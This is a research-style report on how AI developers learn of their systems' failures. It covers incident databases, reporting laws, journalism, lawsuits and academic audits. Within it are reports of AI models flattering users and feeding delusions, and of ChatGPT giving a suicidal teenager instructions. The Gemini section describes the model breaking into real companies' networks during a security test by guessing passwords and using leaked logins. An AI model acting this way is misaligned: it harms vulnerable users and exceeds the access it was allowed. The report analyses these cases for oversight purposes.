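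The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated harm in them rose at least 5,000-fold. Neither figure is a sensible measure of the trend. The same researchers estimated from usage data that bad conversations grew only about 1.7-fold. Even the highest total from the database is less than 3% of the 4 million bad conversations they estimated for 2025.

Their usage-based estimate is uncertain too. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in the usage figures, they found a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation was rising. In the remaining 32% of their simulations, it was unclear whether harm per conversation was rising or falling.

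The search of AIM found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. A developer watching the raw count would see a nearly tenfold rise that mostly reflected newspaper coverage of the subject.

Press attention also shifts for reasons unrelated to harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides AIM's entries into 14 themes and finds that some have taken a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go. The OECD also notes that overall coverage of incidents has recently grown, but more slowly than AI news in general.

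### Which countries, companies and harms appear

By May 2024, four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database, according to Agarwal and Nene. *The Guardian* was the most common source, followed by *The Verge* and *The New York Times*. The group of contributors has since grown to at least 123, but a single editor's project can still change the totals. The additions from May to July 2026 include a cluster of reports from Kosovo, which Atherton attributes to the editorial process. A plot of incidents by country would show a jump for Kosovo even if AI systems' behavior had not changed.

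The United States accounted for 424 of AIAAIC's 905 incidents and India for 21. Part of this gap arises because American companies make many of the systems, and AIAAIC's country field can refer to where a system comes from as well as where it did harm. But India has about four times as many people as the United States, and its people seem unlikely to experience only a twentieth as many AI failures.

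Incidents are also concentrated in a few companies. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of them. OpenAI does not file with the SEC, but in the full collection it had more incidents than any SEC filer except Alphabet. These firms have very many users, so their share is weak evidence that their products are more dangerous than a small company's. Fame also raises their share, because a chatbot's failure is more newsworthy if readers have heard of the chatbot.

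The choice of database greatly affects how many incidents a study finds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from AIM, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. In 112 cases, the reports had too little detail to identify the kind of harm the child had suffered.

Slow harms are the hardest to fit into any of these collections. Li and colleagues point out that the AIID and AIAAIC define an incident as a single event, which AIAAIC's definition calls "sudden". Damage that builds up over months, such as a decline in critical thinking, has no single date, so it usually enters the record only if it ends in an event. Jiao and colleagues describe a 14-year-old boy who spent months in a relationship with a companion chatbot on Character.AI before he died by suicide. They note that perhaps no single message in such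 a relationship would cross a safety threshold. A child who became just as dependent but did not die would probably never appear in a database.

### How long an entry takes

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the time from an event to its entry in a database. The closest figure comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who compared the date the harm began with the database's listed date for the incident. Where they knew both, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. The gap was 5 days or less for a quarter of these incidents and 485 days or more for another quarter.

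The date listed in AIM is the publication date of the news report, while the other two list the date when the incident supposedly happened. The entry appears later, after a lag that Atherton says varies considerably. Some of the 148 additions in mid-2026 came from editors working through old articles. However, the 117 days may be slightly too high, because the researchers used 1 January as the start date when they knew only the year in which a harm began.

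Because the databases lag by months, they are a poor way to alert developers to new failures. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy in about three days, and Anthropic took at most 30 days to recognise that it was misrouting requests. The delay also distorts trends, since the latest months show fewer incidents than they will once editors have caught up.

### Estimating what the databases miss

Epidemiologists often have to estimate how many cases of a disease no list contains. One method, capture–recapture, comes from counting animals and compares two incomplete lists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one database has 200 incidents from a given year, another has 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database therefore contains 60 of the first one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, and its total is 150, there must have been 500. In general,

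N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists, and m is the number of incidents on both. The two databases together hold 200 + 150 − 60 = 290 different incidents, so they have missed 210.

The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't change an incident's chance of being on the other. This is false for AI incidents, because both lists come from the press. The table shows how the estimate changes when the assumptions fail.

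| What is really going on | Incidents on both lists | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lists are independent | 60 | 500 | 500 |
| Both lists favour big stories | 80 | 375 | 500 |
| Researchers overlook a quarter of the matches | 45 | 667 | 500 |
| Half of all incidents never reach the press | 60 | 500 | 1,000 |

In the second row, 100 of the 500 incidents are big stories. The first database has 80% of the big stories and 30% of the other incidents, and the second has 70% and 20%. The databases still list 200 and 150 incidents, but the overlap grows to 80 and the estimate falls to 375. This pattern arises when editors read the same newspapers or when databases copy from each other. AIAAIC was the source of 25 of the AIID's incidents in May 2024.

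Matching errors have the opposite effect. If researchers don't notice that two differently worded entries describe the same event, they undercount the overlap and the estimate comes out too high. AIM's duplicates and vague summaries make such errors likely.

The last row shows the most serious problem. Both databases draw independently on the 500 incidents that newspapers covered, and the method correctly estimates 500. But it misses another 500 that no newspaper could have learned of, and the estimate would be the same however many of them there were. Finding those would take a list that does not depend on journalists, such as hospital records or the developers' own logs.

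### What the law makes developers report

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have tried to get reports from the companies themselves. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Both cover only a few developers of the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act sets separate reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models (Article 55) and for "high-risk" systems (Article 73), such as software that screens job applicants.

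| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, since January 2026 | Catastrophic harm, or certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; in an emergency, police or another suitable authority |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same | 72 hours | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
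| AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread breach | The national market surveillance authority |

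The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028. Article 73 concerns only such systems, so it presumably has little practical effect until then.

None of the four provisions requires anyone to publish individual reports. California's office will produce an annual summary from 2027 that anonymizes and combines the incidents. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports in the EU go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or share them. They also argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious. As of May 2026, they knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific reports.

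Almost none of the failures described so far would clearly have required a report under SB 53. GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's antisemitic posts and Claude's misrouted requests were neither catastrophes nor losses of control as the law defines them.

Even under a law with a much lower threshold, developers could report only what they had already noticed, so they would learn nothing new from their own reports. The deadlines do not speed up detection, because they start when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it. A company that took 30 days to recognise a fault and another 15 to report it would have met California's deadline. A short deadline might even give staff a reason to put off deciding that something is an incident.

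A developer could learn from other developers' reports if the authorities passed them on. Developers might learn from a combined annual summary that another company had lost control of a model, but probably not in enough detail for engineers to check their own. Under the AI Act, a hospital or bank that identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system must immediately inform the system's provider, before it tells the authorities. This is the only duty among these laws that clearly gives a developer information from outside the company, and it will be most useful when customers, rather than the developer, see the system's results.

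The AI Act may also help indirectly by requiring providers to collect and analyse data about their systems after release, which may lead them to find more failures. But the Act doesn't specify a method of analysis, according to Mengesha and colleagues, and neither does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

### What companies tell their investors

Under an older duty, companies listed in the United States must publicly describe, in their SEC filings, any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether these filings covered the 1,901 incidents. They used a language model to sort incidents and filings into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, the model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's (Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

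Half of the incidents belonged to a type of risk that the company mentioned neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as crashes and false answers, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable news. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

This isn't necessarily concealment, since a single bad answer from Google's chatbot is too small to matter to someone deciding whether to buy Alphabet shares. The matching was also generous, because a vague sentence about "inaccuracies" counted as covering a specific false answer. The result suggests that mandatory reports cover the failures that matter to their intended readers. SEC filings are for investors, so they mostly describe failures that could cost the company money.

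### Aviation and medicine

Aviation has two things that AI lacks: government investigators who examine serious accidents and publish the causes, and a confidential NASA system to which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes and near misses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want the United States to copy both, with mandatory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a voluntary, anonymous database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) contains similar ideas and predicts that anonymity would encourage engineers and whistleblowers to describe failures in detail, providing technical information that newspapers cannot.

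Self-driving cars already come close to this model. The US road safety regulator requires their makers to report crashes, and Mengesha and colleagues count these reports among the few sources that let researchers measure harm directly. Crashes are well suited to mandatory reporting because they are sudden, leave physical evidence and nearly always involve someone outside the company.

Drug side effects are a closer comparison for most AI harms, since a patient's headache may or may not come from the pill. Doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to regulators or manufacturers, so the manufacturer does receive outside reports, but most cases still go unreported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that had compared the number of reactions reported with the number that occurred. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, or about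 one report for every 17 reactions.

The under-reporting rate varied too much between studies to justify multiplying every count by 17. In the middle half of the studies it ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could represent anywhere from about 6 to 50 cases. Drug regulators can at least compare the reports with the number of prescriptions. But Mengesha and colleagues found that for most AI systems, no public figure shows how many people use them for a given purpose.

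## Journalists' investigations and lawsuits

The news stories in incident databases are usually short reports of a single event, but reporters occasionally spend months investigating one company's AI system. They can connect cases whose victims don't know of one another, and they sometimes obtain documents the company meant to keep private. Lawyers can go further, because a court can order a company to hand over documents and order its staff to testify.

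### From tip to response

An investigation often starts with a leaked document or a tip from a user or employee. Reporters look for similar cases, check them against chat logs and interviews, and may test the product themselves. Before publishing, they send the company their main findings and ask for a reply by a deadline. The company, or at least its senior management, often first learns of the failure from this request.

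Journalists can prompt a developer to change its product before they publish, as The Wall Street Journal did with its April 2025 investigation of Meta's chatbots. According to EMARKETER's *Meta’s AI companions will cross the line with teens, researchers find*, testers posing as 13- to 17-year-olds held hundreds of conversations with the bots, which escalated to sexual topics. The Journal's article, as reproduced in the AI Incident Database, already reported changes that Meta had made after the Journal shared its findings. For example, accounts registered to minors could no longer use the main Meta AI bot for sexual role-play.

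What a company learns from a journalist's request for comment depends on who there already knew about the fault. Engineers may learn of a fault that nobody had noticed. Executives may learn of one that their staff had noticed but had not told them about. If the executives knew as well, they learn only that the public is about to find out, which gives them more reason to fix the fault. The request goes to the press office, whose job is to answer the reporter, so engineers may hear only part of it.

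### Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids*, based on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. The document set out what staff and contractors should accept from Meta's chatbots when building and training them, and it allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Global News' version of the story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Meta also said it removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, so the change took less than two weeks.

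Meta had known about the practice for much longer. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. Meta's spokesman called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", which is hard to accept given those approvals.

Meta staff had also objected to romantic chatbots long before the Journal's story. Storyboard18 describes a January 2024 message in which Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, opposed romantic AI characters that represented minors and were meant for adults. According to TipRanks, people in several departments had raised concerns about sexual conversations with underage users by the time the story ran. Senator Blackburn's office (2025) sent a letter after the story, on 29 April, and state attorneys general, including the South Carolina Attorney General (2025), sent one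 on 27 May.

Meta therefore already knew about the behaviour Reuters asked about. It learned from the questions that outsiders now had written proof that it allowed this behaviour. A company can't dismiss its own rulebook as an accident or a trick, as it can a tester's conversation.

Meta also said it had not revised other passages that Reuters had asked about. It declined to share the new version, so outsiders could not check it. Deleting a sentence from the rules does not retrain a model, so a bot trained under the old rules could have kept flirting until Meta retrained or filtered it. Meta admitted that it had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently.

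### ChatGPT and delusions, 2025

The New York Times's reporting on ChatGPT and delusions began with people who wrote to the paper or were willing to describe what had happened to them, not with a leaked document. By November 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) had reported nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters also interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, and most of the dates below come from their article.

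| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2020 | A policy researcher at OpenAI tests its language model with questions about suicide and eating disorders, and sometimes gets disturbing, detailed guidance |
| March 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders receive a wave of puzzling emails from users who say ChatGPT understands them as nobody else has; he asks colleagues to look into it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and goes back to the March version |
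| June 2025 | The Times publishes its first long story; OpenAI's head of safety systems tells staff about work to protect vulnerable users |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, which is less validating and resists delusions more, becomes the default model |
| October 2025 | A further update helps the model recognise distress |

OpenAI had evidence by March, and its chief strategy officer says the emails put the behaviour "on our radar". The company took about five more months to release a default model that handled delusions better. It is unclear when in that period OpenAI recognised the fault. It was evidently working on the problem by June, around the time of the first story, so it did not learn of the fault from the Times. Hill and Valentino-DeVries themselves attribute OpenAI's understanding of the problem to a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the sycophancy episode and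 users' reports, online and by email.

The emails did not show OpenAI how common such conversations were. Its investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress in conversations. OpenAI could even have found its usage figures reassuring. The AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky told the Times that to a corporation, a person slowly going insane looks like "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). The MIT study partly supports him, because the people who used ChatGPT most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes.

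Reporters at the Times could also learn from families what happened after the conversation. OpenAI could see from its logs that a user had stopped writing, but not whether that person had gone to hospital or lost interest.

OpenAI had written that its expert testers did not name sycophancy as the problem with the GPT-4o update, but three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. The version OpenAI rolled back to was also too flattering, as Altman conceded when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been sycophantic. The roughly two-day repair therefore ended only the worst of the flattery, and a milder form remained in the default model until August.

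### Gemini's intrusions, September 2026

In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies while the security firm Irregular was testing its hacking skills. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Irregular had told Gemini to retrieve information from a simulated organisation. The organisation had the same name as a real company, and the test system, which should have been isolated, was connected to the internet. In one case, Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a real network. In the other two, it used login details it found in public online repositories.

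Irregular told Google about the intrusions in late July, after news that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the detection delay was about two to three months. Mercer (2026) reported on 7 August in *Irregular Won’t Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit* that the firm would not say whether other developers were affected, although Google already knew that it was. Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, after the Journal's report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*.

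The Journal made the incidents public, but its questions cannot have sped up detection, since Google had already known for seven or eight weeks. They probably did not speed up the repair either. In Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests*, Irregular says it had resolved all known problems on its side weeks earlier.

Google notified the three companies and federal authorities but did not disclose the episode publicly. It said this was because Gemini caused no damage and stopped once it identified the systems as real. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, but the companies had not invited anyone to attack them.

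Public disclosure can help other developers even after the developer concerned has finished its repairs. Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Neither Anthropic nor the affected companies had noticed them. Irregular says it told all the relevant developers about its own tests in late July, so Google's silence probably did them little harm. Developers that used other testing firms had more to learn from a public disclosure.

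### What lawsuits add

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* are wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The complaint drew on Adam's chat logs. According to the Times, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line in those chats, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and, at the end, gave him instructions.

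The full log matters because some failures develop only over many messages. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. A test that sends the model a single question would miss such failures. OpenAI presumably already had Adam's messages on its servers, but it learned from the suit which conversation to read, four months after his death. According to the complaint, OpenAI's software blocked requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm.

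On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a post about the safeguards it hoped to improve. Thubron writes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company later stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18, but relaxed some restrictions on mental health topics a month after that. The fault in long conversations was harder to fix. In October a Stanford psychiatrist who had tested GPT-5 said it was much better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems but still missed harmful patterns that built up over many exchanges. OpenAI says it has made meaningful improvements in how ChatGPT handles long conversations.

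Internal documents take longer to emerge than chat logs. The plaintiff usually gets them through discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must give the other relevant evidence. New Mexico obtained Meta's emails and messages through discovery after suing the company over harm to children. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes a filing in the case that became public in January 2026, two years after Sinha's objection. According to the filing, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, approved minors' access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. If so, Zuckerberg would have learned little from the press stories of 2025 that his staff had not already told him.

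No comparable documents have become public in *Raine*, and the case is moving slowly. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that on 30 January 2026 a San Francisco judge combined 13 suits, including *Raine*, for shared discovery and legal questions. According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), another judge approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side in August. The court does not appear to have set a trial date, more than a year after the Raines sued.

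Similar litigation against social media companies suggests how long this could take. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists the combined federal case under a 2022 number, and Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) gives 15 June 2026 as the date of its first trial. At that pace, a jury would hear *Raine* in about 2029, by which time OpenAI will have replaced GPT-4o many times. Social media cases in New Mexico and California state courts reached verdicts a few months before the federal trial date, so *Raine*, also in a state court, may go somewhat faster.

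Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new lawsuits against the company on 13 and 14 October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. The states' complaints rely heavily on warnings from whistleblowers and on OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI can learn little about its models from a complaint that quotes its own reports, though others may later learn more through discovery.

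Many cases never get that far, because the parties settle and keep the terms secret. Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that Apple settled its part of an antitrust suit by Elon Musk's companies this way in September 2026. That dispute was about competition, but a family can also settle a wrongful death claim in secret. A court can also seal evidence while a case continues, as it has with Adam Raine's full logs. The defendant can still learn from the evidence because it has seen it, but other developers, whose models may have the same fault, cannot.

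### Which failures get a reporter or a lawyer

Both channels favour failures with an identifiable victim. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that survivors of a single school shooting filed 30 suits against OpenAI in one day in September 2026. Each survivor had a real injury, but a developer who counted lawsuits would count one user's conversations 30 times. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to ten million people may cause more total harm without giving any one of them grounds to sue.

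Well-known products also attract more attention. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* notes that nearly all of the reported cases of delusion involved ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. ChatGPT's popularity is one reason for this, and its referrals of users to a journalist are another. The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly suggested that people caught up in conspiracy thinking or distress email Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter it described as "empathetic". Users of a chatbot that had the same fault but never mentioned a journalist would have been less likely to write to one.

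Language and location also affect which cases reach journalists and courts. The individual cases that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe are from places such as Maine, New York, California and Toronto. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the family of a boy who died in April 2026 sued OpenAI in San Francisco with American lawyers. Few families in Lebanon are likely to know that they could do this.

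Leaks depend on employees willing to take a risk, and some who spoke to the Times did so anonymously because they feared losing their jobs. Leaked documents contain only what someone inside the company has already noticed and written down, so engineers rarely learn of an unknown fault from them. Leaks also make careful companies look worse, because reporters and lawyers can quote safety staff's written objections, while a company with no safety staff has no such memos to leak. That gives managers a bad reason to discourage written warnings.

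### Testing the reply that these are extreme cases

Companies often answer that reporters and plaintiffs have picked unusual cases. This is usually true, because ordinary conversations don't prompt investigations or lawsuits. One verified log can show that a system is capable of a failure, but not how often the failure happens. Outsiders mostly depend on the companies' own figures for that.

Meta told the Journal that the tests of its chatbots were so manufactured that the use was "not just fringe, it's hypothetical". But Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its AI's responses to users under 18 over 30 days, so real minors were receiving it. At that rate, if five million minors received 100 responses each in a month (invented numbers), 100,000 of those responses would be sexual. The average also includes homework help and other harmless requests, so the rate among teenagers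 who chatted with romantic characters was probably far higher. The figure also leaves out minors who gave a false age.

OpenAI's version of the argument is better. Altman wrote that serious problems affected "a very small percentage" of users in fragile mental states. After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. That percentage is small, but with 800 million weekly users it comes to 560,000 people, about 11,000 for every case the Times found. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT harmed, because some would have had symptoms anyway. It is also weak evidence about the spring of 2025, when people were using a model that flattered them more.

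In *Raine*, OpenAI objects that the complaint quotes selectively from Adam's chats. It says he told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and had asked people around him for help, and it argues that he misused the product. The fuller logs may well change how a jury sees the cause of his death, but outsiders cannot judge this while the logs are under seal. Whether the safeguards were adequate is a separate question, because they have to work for people who were already suicidal, and OpenAI has acknowledged that long conversations can weaken them.

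Meta likewise accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents", in a statement that The Western Journal quotes. A selection of emails can misrepresent a debate. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* notes that the same documents show Zuckerberg opposing "explicit" conversations with minors while rejecting parental controls. Emails that New Mexico left out could make his reasons look better, but they would not change the fact that Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in January 2024.

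## Academic audits

Academic auditors write their own test cases, give them to a deployed system and count the errors. They can therefore find failures that nobody has complained about, whereas journalists and lawyers usually have to wait until someone is harmed. Auditors can also calculate a failure rate, though only for the cases they wrote.

### From question to publication

Researchers can audit an AI system without the developer's help. They choose a question with a checkable answer, get access to the system, and write prompts or recruit people to use it. They then run the tests, compare error rates between conditions, and write a paper, which other experts review if it goes to a journal.

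In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) examined whether ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's product for medical questions, tells people how urgently they need care. They used the ordinary web interface, so they tested what the public was using but couldn't control settings such as the randomness of the answers.

The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. Three doctors independently rated the urgency of each case on a four-level scale, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department immediately. Their ratings agreed closely (Fleiss' kappa 0.90). For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

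Each of the 60 cases had 16 variants, which differed in whether the patient was Black or white, was a man or a woman, faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and mentioned a comment such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. This made 960 prompts, each in a new conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

In emergencies, 33 of 64 answers (52%) recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The system also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers about patients who could safely stay at home.

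The 52% error rate comes from 64 answers about only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, none of the 128 answers understated the urgency. The audit is therefore strong evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma case, but weak evidence about emergencies in general. It is still more useful to an engineer than most complaints, because the researchers published every prompt and answer.

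### Comparisons that no user can make

One scenario described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 variants that gave only symptoms and history. When the researchers added normal blood test results, the banner appeared in none of the 16. A user who sees no banner can't know that leaving out the blood tests would have produced one, so users wouldn't report this fault.

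Unequal treatment is hard for users to see because each sees only the answer to their own question. A developer's logs can't establish it either, because different groups ask different questions and the logs may not record each user's group. In an audit, researchers can change only one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's race, and compare the answers.

Such comparisons need a lot of data. ChatGPT Health understated the urgency in 19 answers about Black patients (17.0%) and 16 about white patients (14.3%). The true rate for Black patients could plausibly be anywhere from 8 percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues report no significant effect of race, but say they can't rule out one large enough to matter.

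A standard formula shows how many answers would be enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers per group. For 17.0% and 14.3%, n is roughly 2,800. The audit had about 112 per group.

Results for small subgroups can look much more alarming. In the diabetic case with test results, the system understated the urgency in four of eight answers for Black patients and one of eight for white patients. If race made no difference, five errors among 16 answers would still split at least this unevenly 28% of the time.

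The more groups an audit tests, the more likely it is to produce a false alarm. If researchers make 36 independent comparisons and no real differences exist, they have an 84% chance of finding at least one "significant" result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews audits that change only an applicant's name, a method from labour economics. In one, Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons across hiring, lending and medical cases, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

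Other audits in the same review did find bias, including worse advice for names associated with women and racial minorities. The audits may disagree partly because researchers signal a person's group in different ways. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group could change both the size and the direction of the apparent bias. A developer therefore needs to know exactly which cue an audit used before trying to reproduce its result.

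### Test prompts and real questions

The ChatGPT Health audit required each answer to include one of four letters and forbade clarifying questions, constraints that real patients don't impose. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much these constraints affect the results.

The first test gave five general-purpose models a new version of the asthma case. When the models could answer freely, each recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts. When they had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right one in none of 25 attempts, GPT-5.2 in 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 6, while two Claude models still made no mistakes. This suggests that the audit's format exaggerated the danger.

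A second experiment had the opposite result. The researchers gave six models the 60 original cases, without the variations in race, sex and other characteristics. In the emergency cases, 17% of answers understated the urgency in the original format, compared with 50% when the researchers reworded the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely. But all the free answers scored as understating the urgency had recommended same-day care. The scale has no level between going to the emergency department now and seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, so the scoring put same-day advice in the less urgent category. Many answers also told the patient to check something first and, depending on the result, seek more urgent care.

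The format affects the measured failure rate, but not in a consistent direction, so nobody can say whether 52% is too high or too low for real users. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients leave out symptoms, which would make the advice worse. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask real patients about what they left out. Both arguments are plausible, and testing with single prompts can't show which is right.

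The second experiment also showed that the asthma fault was not unique to ChatGPT Health. In the original format, all the errors on emergencies came from the asthma case without test results, which the six models got wrong in 8 of 12 answers. The developers of these models could therefore learn from an audit of OpenAI's product.

Dialect studies have a similar problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) artificially inserted dialect features into prompts and acknowledges that the results may not resemble anything a native speaker would write. A model could react to the awkward wording instead of the dialect.

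### How old the tested models are

Academic studies often test models that are already out of date. *From Minds to Models*, a preprint (a paper posted before peer review) from July 2026, compares how GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo answer questions about different racial groups. OpenAI had replaced all three long before the preprint appeared.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured how common this is. It identified 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks. Most probably measured ability rather than faults, but they involve the same steps as an audit, so their delays are a reasonable guide to delays in audits.

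The researchers scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. For each paper, they measured how far the best model tested scored below the best model publicly available at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, and it grew by about 4 points a year. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points.

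The exact figure depends on a guess about when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave a date. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |

Among the 746 papers that gave a test date and used a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52. This may be because tests typically happen about a year before publication, since assuming that delay gives nearly the same result. Alternatively, researchers who report test dates may take more care to choose a recent model.

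For developers, the top row may matter most, because it compares the tested models with the best ones available when the papers come out. Whether a result is old because the researchers chose an old model or because the journal was slow makes little difference to them. The best available models include competitors' models, so a developer's own newest model may be closer to the one in the paper. Vague reporting also adds to the gap. When researchers reported only "ChatGPT", Gringras and Salahshoor usually counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median gap from 10.45 to 9.01.

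Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 records of published medical papers. For 5,775 of them, they could calculate the lag between the release of the newest model named in the study and the study's publication. If a fault existed from that model's release and the developer first learned of it from the published study, this lag would equal the detection delay.

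The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. Part of the rise occurred because a discontinued model gets a quarter older every quarter. If researchers had kept using the same mix of models as in 2023, the mean would have reached 10.92 quarters. Many researchers moved to newer models, but not quickly enough to keep the lag constant.

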